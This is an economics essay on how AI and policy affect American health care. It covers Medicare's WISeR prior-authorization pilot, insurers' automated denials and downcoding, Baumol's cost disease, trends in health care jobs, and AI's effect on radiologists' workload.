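Under prior authorization, an insurer must approve a service before it will pay for it. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover Medicare patients, made almost 50 million such decisions in 2023 and denied 6.4 per cent, by KFF's count. Patients or doctors appealed about one denial in eight, and the insurers reversed 82 per cent of the denials they reconsidered. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, less than 1 per cent of spending on doctors' services and other outpatient care required approval in 2023, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

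That changed in January 2026 with the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, 41 kinds of service now need approval, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS hired six technology companies, one for each state, and encouraged them to use AI. A doctor can skip the request and treat the patient, but then faces a review, according to Axios' *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge* (2025).

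Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first evaluation in *JAMA* in October 2026. They compared patients' records from the six states with those from the rest of the country over the two years before the pilot and the six months after it began. Back injections fell 15 per cent relative to other states and the other targeted services about 20 per cent, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Between the first and second quarters, the effect shrank from 21 to 9 per cent for injections and from 21 to 18 per cent for the other services.

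As a check, they looked at services that CMS had planned to include and then left out, and found no significant change. In raw figures, however, *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) lists a 2 per cent fall in those services in the pilot states and a 5 per cent rise elsewhere, a gap of about 7 per cent. If that gap reflects a real difference between the states, both effects, also in raw figures, would shrink to about 13 per cent, which is still a large fall in six months.

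In the running example, at RAND's elasticity, the lower price leads patients to use about 3 per cent more of a service. A new approval rule reduced use by about five times that amount within months. Under such a rule, a pain clinic that spends a third of its hours on injections would lose about 5 per cent of its work, more than it could hope to gain from lower prices.

The first-quarter drop was probably due partly to disorganization. CMS wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials, according to Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days against a limit of three. Ohio's missed an already extended deadline to get its online portal working. The contractors mostly blamed a rushed start. The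 Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the letters by suing. Its own account, Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, also describes reports of harm to patients, and Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, cites 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait from the records.

The most questionable part of the design is how CMS pays the contractors. They earn a share of the spending they avert, so they gain from each denial that stands. As safeguards, CMS requires a human clinician to review each denial, cancels a contractor's payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and reduces its pay for poor quality scores. Few patients in private plans appeal denials, so the appeal rule is probably a weaker safeguard than it appears.

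WISeR may not last. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a House committee had approved a bill to stop its funding, and the current stopgap spending law expires on 11 December 2026.

### Is the refused care waste?

Insurers and CMS argue that much care does not help patients. CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up about 25 per cent of American health spending. Even Miranda Yaver, who calls WISeR a failure, grants in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026) that paying for each service can encourage doctors to order too many. Refusing to cover a useless back injection also spares the patient its side effects, and lower spending holds down premiums for everyone.

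The best evidence on insurers' limits comes from prescription drugs. In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (2023), Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied approval rules in Medicare's drug plans. The rules cut use of the affected drugs by 27 per cent. About half of the patients who didn't get the drug took a related one, and the rest took nothing. The rules reduced spending by 96 dollars per person a year and added about 10 dollars in paperwork costs. The researchers judged that the savings probably exceeded what the lost drugs were worth to patients.

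Doctors reply that insurers refuse much care that is not waste. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 13 per cent of the requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied met Medicare's own coverage rules. Patients also wait longer for care. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks under the WISeR pilot for procedures that used to be completed in about two. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) quotes doctors and patients calling the pilot "horrendous". In a poll reported by KFF Health News, nearly three-quarters of the public see prior authorization as a major problem.

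Insurers have a fairly strong case for limiting back injections, because there is little evidence that the injections help for long. Nobody yet knows whether the injections that stopped were the useless ones, which Neprash calls "the key question we can’t yet answer". If doctors are learning to word their requests so that the same patients are approved, as Barnett suspects, the lasting effect will be mostly extra paperwork.

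### Denials at speed

AI also affects claims that insurers receive after treatment. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it was used for low-cost tests. Even so, the case suggests that requiring a doctor's signature may not protect jobs, because at 1.2 seconds a claim one doctor could sign 24,000 in an eight-hour day.

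A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. The timing doesn't prove that the software caused the rise. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, describe lawsuits, congressional investigations and hospitals leaving insurers' networks over reports of blanket denials by AI. They also accept that faster reviews could get patients treated sooner. An insurer could let AI approve the obvious cases at once and leave people to decide the rest.

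For nursing homes and rehabilitation centres, a doubled denial rate means fewer patients and fewer staff, whatever productivity gains they make themselves.

### Higher codes and lower payments

Doctors' use of AI to write notes has also led to an argument about the price of a visit. American doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels, based on how complicated the decisions were or how long the visit took. In 2025 Medicare paid about 90 dollars for a level 3 visit with an established patient and about 125 dollars for level 4. An AI scribe that records every problem the patient mentions gives the doctor grounds to bill at the higher level.

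Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients a week, half billed at level 3 and half at level 4. If better notes move ten visits from level 3 to level 4, revenue rises by about 3 per cent with no extra patients. Part of the rise in billing at UCSF came from such shifts. Some of that may well be fair, since busy doctors used to leave out work they had done, but the payer still spends more.

Insurers have responded with downcoding, paying for a lower level than the doctor billed. From October 2025, Cigna's policy let it pay for some level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower. The policy was aimed at doctors who bill higher levels more often than their peers. The doctor can send in the notes and ask for the difference. Insurers see downcoding as price control, since the visit hasn't changed. Doctors object that software lowers their payment without checking the record, and that patients with several illnesses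 take more time than average.

In the example, an insurer that downcodes ten visits cancels the gain exactly, and both sides have paid for software. A small practice without staff to file appeals could end up worse off than before.

### Why an insurer may not mind higher spending

One American rule weakens insurers' incentive to cut spending. The Affordable Care Act requires them to spend on care at least 80 per cent of premiums from individuals and small firms, and 85 per cent of premiums from large firms, or refund the difference. Medicare Advantage plans also have an 85 per cent minimum.

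Suppose an insurer at the 85 per cent limit spends 850 dollars a member on care. It can charge up to 1,000 dollars without owing refunds, which leaves 150 for running costs and profit. If AI cuts the cost of care by 10 per cent, to 765 dollars, the most the insurer can charge falls to 900 dollars, and the amount left for running costs and profit falls to 135.

Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone tested this in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (2019). When the rule took effect, insurers that had been spending too little raised their spending on claims by almost exactly the shortfall, 7 per cent in the individual market and 2 per cent in the group market. Premiums did not fall. An insurer like this puts fairly little pressure on a clinic to limit care, so more of the saving from AI may go into extra care.

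The rule matters only to insurers near the limit. Several of the largest spent close to 90 per cent of premiums on care in 2025, and for them each dollar of refused care was a dollar of profit. The rule also doesn't apply to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves, and these employers insure more than 60 per cent of Americans with insurance through work. WISeR's contractors have no minimum.

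### Billing and claims jobs

Many people work in medical billing and insurance claims. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 190,000 medical records specialists, including the coders who turn clinical notes into bills, and more than 400,000 billing clerks, many of whom work outside health care. Health insurers employ roughly half a million people, in claims and all other jobs combined.

AI makes each request, denial and appeal quicker to produce, which would cut hours if the number of disputes stayed the same. But the number will rise, as in the Jevons paradox, because an insurer reviews a service when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs 30 dollars of staff time and one request in ten fails review, only services above 300 dollars are worth checking. If software lowers the cost to 3 dollars, the threshold falls to 30 dollars, and an ordinary blood test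 might be worth checking.

An example can show which effect is larger. In survey figures that AJMC reports, a practice handles 39 requests a week and spends nearly 13 hours on them, or about 20 minutes each. The other numbers below are invented. Before AI, the insurer spends 10 minutes on each request and denies 8 per cent, and the practice appeals one denial in eight. With AI, the practice spends 7 minutes on each request. The insurer's software approves the easy ones, and a clinician checks each denial. Denials rise to 15 per cent, and the practice appeals all of them.

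| Hours a week | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, writing requests | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Practice, appeals | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Insurer, first review | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Insurer, appeals | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Total | 20.1 | 11.4 |

Total hours fall by 43 per cent even with a fifteenfold rise in appeals. To keep everyone busy, insurers would have to require approval for about three-quarters more services than they do now. That is conceivable, because traditional Medicare has only just begun requiring approval. But private insurers have promised to require approval for fewer services and to adopt standard electronic requests by 2027, according to Undark (2026).

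Past experience suggests caution about the savings. American doctors and hospitals have sent nearly all their claims electronically for years, yet administrative costs are still high. Hospitals in Washington reported adding staff to cope with WISeR. But electronic claims only moved the forms faster, and people still had to write and argue over them, whereas current AI can write the request, read the denial and draft the appeal. So billing and claims offices will probably shrink over the next decade, though more slowly than the technology would allow, and clerks will lose more of the work than the nurses and doctors who judge disputed cases.

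## Rising wages and incomes, and Baumol's cost disease

A service can gain workers because of productivity gains in other industries. *The Rise of Healthcare Jobs* (Gottlieb, Mahoney and colleagues, 2026) reports that jobs in American health care grew 2.1 per cent a year between 1980 and 2022, compared with 1.1 per cent in the rest of the economy. Care did not get cheaper over that period, so the break-even formula can't explain the growth. The usual explanations are that other industries needed fewer workers per unit of output and that Americans got richer and older.

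### Baumol's two sectors

The economist William Baumol set out the first explanation in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). He divided the economy into a sector where technology keeps raising output per hour and a sector where customers buy the labour itself. A half-hour horn quintet, for example, always takes two and a half hours of the players' combined time to perform.

Suppose 50 people make goods and 50 provide care, and each produces one unit a week. If productivity in goods then doubles, employers there can pay twice as much, measured in goods, and care employers have to match them or lose their staff. A unit of care still takes one person a week, so its price relative to goods doubles, from one unit of goods to two.

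Baumol then asked what happens if people go on buying goods and care in the same proportion. With G workers left in goods:

2 × G = 100 − G, so G ≈ 33

Care ends up with about 67 workers. Output of both rises from 50 units to 67, so people have a third more of everything, including the service whose relative price doubled. Care's share of total spending rises from a half to two-thirds. Repeating the doubling gives this:

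| Goods productivity | Goods workers | Care workers | Output of each | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11% |

Each doubling of productivity adds less to the whole economy than the last, because fewer people work in the sector where it happens. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) applies this to AI. If most new hiring is in health care, even large gains inside clinics may only offset the drag on average productivity.

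The result in this example depends heavily on the fixed proportion. Let σ (sigma) be the percentage by which purchases of care fall relative to goods when care's relative price rises 1 per cent. Baumol's case is σ = 0. If σ is 0.5, care ends with 59 workers instead of 67. If σ is 1, care keeps its 50 workers, and above 1 it loses workers. So a service with slow productivity growth gains jobs only if buyers are reluctant to give it up as its relative price rises. If the service's productivity grows faster than that of goods, the same reluctance reduces its jobs, as in Bessen's condition.

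In the model, 17 people also move from factories to care without friction. Gottlieb and colleagues checked whether American regions that lost manufacturing jobs gained health care jobs. Health care grew nearly everywhere, and only slightly faster in the old manufacturing regions, where it made up for 11 per cent of the lost factory jobs. The figure was about 3 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women.

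### Tests on industries and countries

In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), William Nordhaus tested the model on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Prices rose faster in industries with slow productivity growth, as Baumol predicted. But the real output of those industries fell relative to others, so buyers did not keep the proportions fixed. Outside manufacturing, industries with fast productivity growth added hours and jobs more slowly than the rest. These results look more like the σ = 0.5 case than Baumol's own.

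Jochen Hartwig, also in 2008, tested the cost disease using health spending in 19 rich countries. If the cost disease drives spending, spending should rise fastest when wages across the economy grow faster than productivity, and Hartwig found that it did. I would put less weight on this than on Nordhaus, because when labour's share of income is steady, the gap between wage growth and productivity growth roughly equals general inflation. Health spending in cash terms would therefore have some link with that gap even without Baumol's mechanism.

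American pay doesn't fit Baumol's simple model either, in which care employers only have to keep up with pay elsewhere. Gottlieb and colleagues found that real earnings in health care grew 1.1 per cent a year from 1980 to 2022, against 0.7 per cent in other industries. Nurses did best, at 1.4 per cent. Rising education levels explain little of this faster growth. Health care employers raised pay faster than other employers and still hired twice as fast, probably because demand for care was growing, which the cost disease alone doesn't cause.

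### Is health care really a slow sector?

All this assumes that productivity in care grows slowly, but the statistics on that are poor. Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth argued in 2003 that Baumol's disease had been cured, because productivity growth in American services had caught up with the rest of the economy after 1995. Health care did not contribute to that improvement. But public hospitals don't sell their services at a price, so statisticians count operations and appointments without accounting for their quality.

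Heart attacks show how much this can matter. Cutler and McClellan found that the cost of treating a heart attack rose by about 10,000 dollars between 1984 and 1998, while patients' life expectancy rose by about a year, which they valued at around 70,000 dollars. In a 1998 paper with Joseph Newhouse and Dahlia Remler, they calculated that the real cost of heart attack care, adjusted for survival, was falling by about 1 per cent a year. On that measure, heart attack care looks like a sector with productivity growth.

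Robert Pearl, former head of the Permanente Medical Group, a large doctors' practice in California, argues the opposite in Newsday. American health spending rose from $1.4 trillion in 2000 to more than $5.3 trillion, while life expectancy barely changed. Pearl blames hospitals that meet demand by hiring instead of redesigning care, and a payment system that rewards volume. Life expectancy is a blunt measure of health care because it also reflects drug overdoses, diet and car crashes. But researchers who adjust for quality have tended to choose conditions where treatment improved a lot. Official figures probably understate productivity growth in health care, though it has probably still been slower than in manufacturing.

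The argument matters less for forecasting jobs than it seems. If treating a heart attack now takes twice the staff time and the patient lives a year longer, productivity adjusted for quality may well have risen, but the hospital still needs twice the staff to treat the same number of patients. Better quality by itself adds jobs only by attracting more patients, as it did with cataract surgery.

### Where AI saves the most time

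Baumol's example had one sector with fast productivity growth and one with slow growth, and AI could speed up either. In the table, there are 100 workers throughout, half of them in care at the start, and labour is the only cost.

| What AI does | Relative price of care | Care workers, σ = 0 | Care workers, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles productivity in other work only | doubles | 67 | 59 |
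| Doubles it in other work, adds 10% in care | up 82% | 65 | 57 |
| Doubles it in both | no change | 50 | 50 |
| Doubles it in care only | halves | 33 | 41 |

If AI speeds up other work more than care, care takes a larger share of jobs and spending, even without using AI itself. Note-taking software has raised the number of doctors' visits by under 2 per cent, so today's clinics are close to the first row, provided AI has much larger effects elsewhere. If AI speeds up care itself, care becomes relatively cheaper, and whether it keeps its staff depends on the price elasticity of demand. Most estimates for patients are well below 1, so the last row means fewer care workers.

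In the first row, care employment benefits from the gap in productivity growth between the sectors. A hospital planner who reads that AI will transform the economy therefore can't conclude anything about nursing jobs without knowing how much of the change will happen in hospitals.

The first row also depends on AI raising pay in the other sector, which forces care employers to raise theirs. If AI replaces office workers instead, some of them will look for care jobs, putting downward pressure on wages there. Newcomers would become home care aides first, because the required certificate takes weeks or months to earn. Doctors' pay is much better protected, because their training takes 11 to 15 years. Care could still gain workers if lower wages made it cheaper, but those workers would be paid less than in Baumol's account.

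### Do richer people buy more care?

Baumol's fixed proportions don't account for how people change what they buy as they get richer. If the income elasticity of demand for care is above 1, care's share of spending rises with income even when its relative price doesn't change.

Robert Hall and Charles Jones argued in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007) that the income elasticity of health spending is well above 1. Each extra thing people buy in a given year adds less to their satisfaction than the last, while an extra year of life adds a whole year's satisfaction. As incomes grow, it makes sense to spend a larger share of them on living longer.

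Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending. Suppose satisfaction is zero at 10,000 dollars a year. Then someone who spends c dollars a year would value an extra year of life at c × ln(c / 10,000). That is about 55,000 dollars for someone who spends 40,000 a year and about 166,000 for someone who spends 80,000, so the value triples when spending doubles between these two levels. Hall and Jones built a much fuller version of this model and projected that the best share of spending for Americans to devote to health would probably pass 30 per cent by the middle of this century.

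Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo tried to measure the effect of income on health spending in *Income and Health Spending* (2013). Comparing rich and poor people can't isolate this effect, because illness also makes people poorer. They instead used the oil price, which rose steeply in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s, raising and then lowering incomes in the parts of the American South with large oil reserves. Hospital spending there followed incomes, with an elasticity of 0.7 and a 95 per cent confidence interval that reached 1.1. At an elasticity of 0.7, health spending rises with income but more slowly, so growing incomes can't explain why its share of the economy more than tripled in fifty years.

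The 0.7 estimate may be too low for a whole country, because it comes from comparing localities. An oil boom in one part of Texas doesn't change which treatments exist, but a country that gets richer may pay for research and more generous insurance. A local comparison misses both, much as the RAND experiment missed the hospitals that Medicare led people to build. The estimate may also overstate the increase in care, because the study measured spending, and part of the 0.7 may be higher local pay. Hall and Jones's figure comes from a model fitted to the trend it is meant to explain, so I'd take 0.7 as the working estimate and treat anything much above 1 as speculative.

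Income, price and productivity can go into one formula. Let incomes and wages both grow by y per cent a year and care productivity by a per cent, and let labour be the whole cost. The relative price of care then rises by y − a. With η (eta) for the income elasticity and ε for the price elasticity:

yearly change in care jobs per head of population = (η − ε) × y − (1 − ε) × a

With ε at 0.2 and incomes growing 2 per cent a year, the results are:

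| Income elasticity | Growth in care jobs per head if care productivity is flat | Care productivity growth that would stop it | Years to regain jobs after a one-off 30% cut in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0% a year | 1.25% a year | 29 |
| 1.0 | 1.6% a year | 2.0% a year | 18 |
| 1.3 | 2.2% a year | 2.75% a year | 13 |

The last column starts from the 25 per cent fall in headcount that a 30 per cent cut in hours causes when labour is the whole cost. Rising incomes reverse that fall, but slowly. If AI raised income growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year, the recovery in the top row would take 19 years instead of 29. Demand for care would rise much less if most of the extra income went to a few shareholders rather than to ordinary patients, since a few people can use only so much care.

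### Services people want from a person

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that as AI makes ordinary products cheap, spending will move towards a "relational sector" of services whose value depends partly on a human providing them. This sector includes nurses, therapists, teachers, childcare workers and hotel staff.

Imas builds on a 2021 paper in *Econometrica* by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri. They attributed over 75 per cent of the movement of workers from farms to factories and then to services to rising income, and the rest to changes in relative prices. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 per cent now, because people don't eat proportionally more as they get richer. If income effects are that strong, employment can move towards services provided by people even when AI speeds up every sector equally.

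Imas also argues that people want things partly because others can't have them, and that extra income doesn't satisfy this desire. In an experiment Imas ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, and an AI-made one 21 per cent more. Imas points out that the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the gap is much wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

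The evidence for health care is thin. A patient might pay extra for a nurse who remembers their name, but probably not for a human to read a blood test, and bids for art prints are weak evidence about either. Comin and colleagues' result is also for services as a whole. The one careful estimate for hospitals is 0.7, while Imas's argument requires a value above 1. Therapy, home care and private nursing may be different, because people are mostly buying the contact, but nobody seems to have measured them in the same way.

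The economist Philip Trammell argues in a comment on the essay that comparing rich and poor households is misleading. The rich have always spent more on human performers, and we are hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages, yet performers' share of our spending is close to zero because people kept inventing new things to buy that needed no performer. AI will presumably speed up such inventions. Imas already accepts in the essay that labour's share of the whole economy may fall, and claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy. That narrower claim seems right to me, but it doesn't settle how many jobs there will be.

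### If richer people work less

Imas and Baumol both consider how many workers employers want. Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, looks at how many people want to work. The Wall Street Journal had asked a panel of economists how AI would affect the total number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, two expected a gain, and five, including Chandar, expected a loss.

Chandar expects AI to make people so much richer over about 50 years that fewer of them will choose to work in their prime working years. A higher wage encourages work by making each hour worth more, but it also discourages work by making people rich enough to want time off. Income from owning capital has only the second effect, which is why European aristocrats hunted and went to balls instead of working. Chandar expects AI to spread that kind of income through shareholdings or government payments. He says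 he could be wrong if people still need wages, enjoy their work, or want the new things that money buys.

History partly supports this. People in Western countries worked about 40 per cent more hours in the mid-nineteenth century than they do today, but the share of American households with children that have a working adult has stayed around 90 per cent for decades. So far, people have used wealth to shorten the working week rather than leave work.

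The two kinds of adjustment affect employment in care differently. In Baumol's example, if a quarter of the 100 workers stopped working, care would employ two-thirds of the remaining 75, or 50, the same number as before. If instead everyone cut their hours by a tenth, a hospital would need 11 per cent more people to provide the same amount of care.

### Health care jobs in 2025 and 2026

American job figures look at first like Baumol's table. According to U.S. Bank, health care added 387,000 jobs in 2025, while the whole economy added 116,000. Fortune (2026) gives 693,000 for health care, but that figure includes social assistance, which covers childcare and services for elderly and disabled people. *Is This A Healthcare Economy?* (Wager, Hughes-Cromwick and colleagues) covers the year to September 2026, and J News Network (2026), in *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November*, covers the latest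 month.

| Period | Health care | Rest of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | +387,000 | −271,000 |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | +372,000 | +124,000 |
| November 2026 | +17,000 | −23,000 |

Health care now has a record 11.7 per cent of American jobs. Its share of job growth is much less useful, because total job growth is so small that the share swings wildly. Health care accounted for three-quarters of job growth in the year to September, but under half in the year before November, when it added an average of 30,000 of the 67,000 jobs gained each month. Its own growth rate is steadier, at 2.0 per cent in the year to September, close to the average of about 2.2 per cent since 2011.

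That steadiness is a reason not to attribute the boom to AI, since health care kept hiring at roughly its usual pace while hiring elsewhere stalled. Kosali Simon, a health economist at Indiana University, says in the Irsay Institute's *Kosali Simon Discusses How Health Care Has Become a Dominant Engine* (2026), "Health care is not as discretionary — it has to grow." The stall elsewhere could be Baumol's mechanism, with offices producing more with fewer people, but it could equally be weak demand. Wager and colleagues trace it mainly to information, finance and government, and government job cuts at least have little to do with productivity. Distinguishing these explanations requires output figures as well as job counts.

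Figures for single months are even less reliable. Health care lost 28,000 jobs in February 2026, its first decline in more than four years, but Pearl attributes the loss to a nurses' strike in California. November's figure of 17,000 could be noise or the start of a slowdown, with the Medicaid cuts due to begin in January.

### How much of the growth is ageing

Elior Cohen, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, found that states where the share of people aged 75 and over grew most also saw health care's share of jobs grow most. Cohen doesn't put a percentage on the effect of ageing, but a rough estimate is possible. U.S. Bank reports that Americans aged 55 and over are 30 per cent of the population and account for 57 per cent of health spending, so spending per head is about three times as high for them as for younger people. In 2010 they were about 25 per cent of the population. If each age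 group's use of care had stayed the same, this population shift alone would have raised care per head by about 7 per cent by 2023, or 0.5 per cent a year.

Ageing explains roughly a quarter of the 2.2 per cent yearly growth in health jobs, and population growth adds about 0.6 points. Of the remaining 1.1 points or so, the income formula accounts for 0.85 if incomes per head grew 1.7 per cent a year, care productivity was flat and the income elasticity is 0.7. This close fit may be partly luck, because the numbers are crude and insurance also expanded after 2014. Still, the ageing of the baby boomers, which is the popular explanation, accounts for only part of the growth in health care.

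Ageing raises demand for some jobs much more than for others. Home health and personal care aides, who help people wash, dress and eat, rose from about 11 per cent of health care workers in 2011 to nearly 17 per cent in 2024, and accounted for almost 40 per cent of the sector's growth. The oldest baby boomers turned 80 this year, so demand for aides should keep rising for a long time. Current AI speeds up little of their work, which makes theirs the health care job closest to Baumol's quintet.

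Aides' pay is low. Jobs in social services for elderly and disabled people, where many aides work, paid an average of $34,990 in 2024, according to City Journal. Cohen doubts that enough people will take these jobs. Women make up 84 per cent of aides and immigrants about 30 per cent, but women's participation in the workforce is already at a record and immigration has fallen. If wages have to rise to attract other workers, care will cost more, and Cohen expects some families to provide it themselves, which would take some women out of paid jobs.

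## Radiology worked through, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and scans. Hinton thought it obvious that software would do this better within five years, or perhaps ten, and added that "we've got plenty of radiologists already", according to Chicago Booth Review. In 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images.

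Training takes about five years, so if residency programmes had followed the advice to stop training radiologists, the first missing graduating class would have been 2021's. The United States would now have over 5,000 fewer radiologists, a reduction of about one in seven.

### Ten years of numbers

The number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, cited in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Medicare records show growth of 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, according to the American College of Radiology. Relative to population, the growth was small. Researchers at Yale counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 (11.1 per 100,000 people) and 38,306 in 2022 (11.5 per 100,000), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in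 training positions*.

Radiologists' pay averaged $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent from 2024. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts the rise over the ten years to 2025 at about 48 per cent. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so real pay rose by about a tenth.

Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, about one for every five radiologists. Many of those jobs were open because someone had moved to another hospital, so the total overstates the shortage. *Navigating the Radiologist Shortage*, by the staffing firm Medicus Healthcare Solutions, cites a federal forecast of a shortfall of 2,450 full-time radiologists in 2027, or about 6 per cent. Medicus also cites a median of 188 days to fill a post.

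Scan volumes are in dispute. In April 2026 David Cutler and Lev Klarnet wrote that falling use of imaging had let the country manage without more radiologists, but they relied on research that ended in 2016. Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists* cites a contrary study in which caseloads rose 31 per cent from 2018. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez 2026) reports that the profession's own research institute replied in October, and that a co-author of the research Cutler had cited said it should not be used to judge demand today. The institute has an interest in the answer, but it is right that the research is out of date, because imaging was flat in the early 2010s and has grown fast since.

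### Two readers become one

The strongest evidence that AI saves radiologists time comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the trial, AI scored the images, and about nine in ten then went to one radiologist and the rest to two. This cut the readings per woman from 2 to about 1.1, a measured reduction of 44 per cent.

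Accuracy did not fall when radiologists used AI. Among the first 80,033 women, they found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 with standard reading, a difference just short of statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. In a later analysis, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, with no significant rise in false positives. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also reports 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. That fall was not significant, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was no worse.

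Results outside the trial were in the same direction. In Denmark, reading work fell 33.5 per cent after screening centres introduced AI, and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

The 44 per cent reduction in work does not apply to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop. To save as much work, American clinics would have to let AI clear some mammograms with no human reader.

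### Drafted reports

Software that drafts reports could matter more, because it applies to every kind of scan. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,980 X-ray readings with AI drafts at Northwestern University's hospitals. Radiologists documented them 15.5 per cent more efficiently than comparable readings without drafts, and colleagues who checked the reports saw no change in accuracy. The study did not assign the tool at random.

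AI drafts can also improve reports without removing anyone from the process. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a prospective hospital study, junior radiologists' reports scored 4.36 for quality when they started from an AI draft, compared with 4.12 when they wrote their own. A senior radiologist still reviewed and finalized every report.

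Tools that flag abnormalities save less time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that they can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which flags are false. Andrew Moriarity, a radiologist, compares them to early self-driving cars, which needed more people than ordinary cars. He told Issue Number One (*AI promised productivity gains for radiologists*, 2026) that "we're much closer to 2010 for healthcare AI than we are to 2026".

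### How much of the job is reading?

Estimates of the share of a radiologist's time spent interpreting images differ widely. Works in Progress gives 36 per cent, from observations in three hospitals in 2012. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) gives 66.7 per cent, the average of two studies, one of which seems to use the same observations.

Most of the gap comes from differing definitions. Langlotz counts procedures together with reading, while the lower figure leaves out procedures and teaching and counts meals as part of the working day. Neither figure describes a typical radiologist very well. Half of American radiologists did no interventional work (procedures guided by imaging, such as opening a blocked vessel) in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among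 Fewer Radiologists* (2026). Reading probably takes at least two-thirds of their day.

Langlotz then estimated how much 15 kinds of AI would shorten each task within five years, using published evidence where it existed and his own judgement elsewhere. He estimated that AI drafting would cut reading time by 20 per cent, and that AI would handle 40 per cent of X-rays and half of mammograms without a radiologist. Automatic selection of scan settings would cut the time spent choosing them by 60 per cent, while software that looks for extra findings would add 2 per cent to reading time. In total, radiologists' hours would fall by 33 per cent, with a range of 14 to 49 per cent.

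A good part of that saving depends on AI reading scans without a radiologist. If a radiologist reads every scan and his other assumptions are unchanged, reading time falls by about a quarter. That saves 16 per cent of all hours, and quicker preparation and communication save about 7 per cent more, for a total of roughly 23 per cent.

The saving so far must be far smaller. If half of radiologists had drafting software and it saved 15.5 per cent of their reading time on every kind of scan, radiologists' total working hours would fall by 5 per cent. Works in Progress cites an estimate that only 48 per cent of radiologists were using any AI in 2024.

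### Who pays, and why volume grew

Insurers and Medicare pay for most scans, and patients pay a share that often doesn't change when costs fall. The price elasticity for MRI among insured American employees is about 0.29. Suppose radiologists' work is a quarter of the cost of a scan. A 23 per cent saving in their time then lowers the cost by about 6 per cent, and even if all of that saving were passed on to patients, they would have less than 2 per cent more scans. The elasticity would have to be around 4 for radiologists' employment to break even.

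Fees have barely moved in real terms. Between 2010 and 2021, prices for scans of people with employer insurance rose 22.5 per cent while consumer prices rose 24.3 per cent, according to *Decomposition of medical imaging spending growth between 2010 and 2021*. At an elasticity of 0.29, a real fall that small adds less than half a per cent to volume. Medicare's efficiency adjustment lowers radiologists' fees only a little further.

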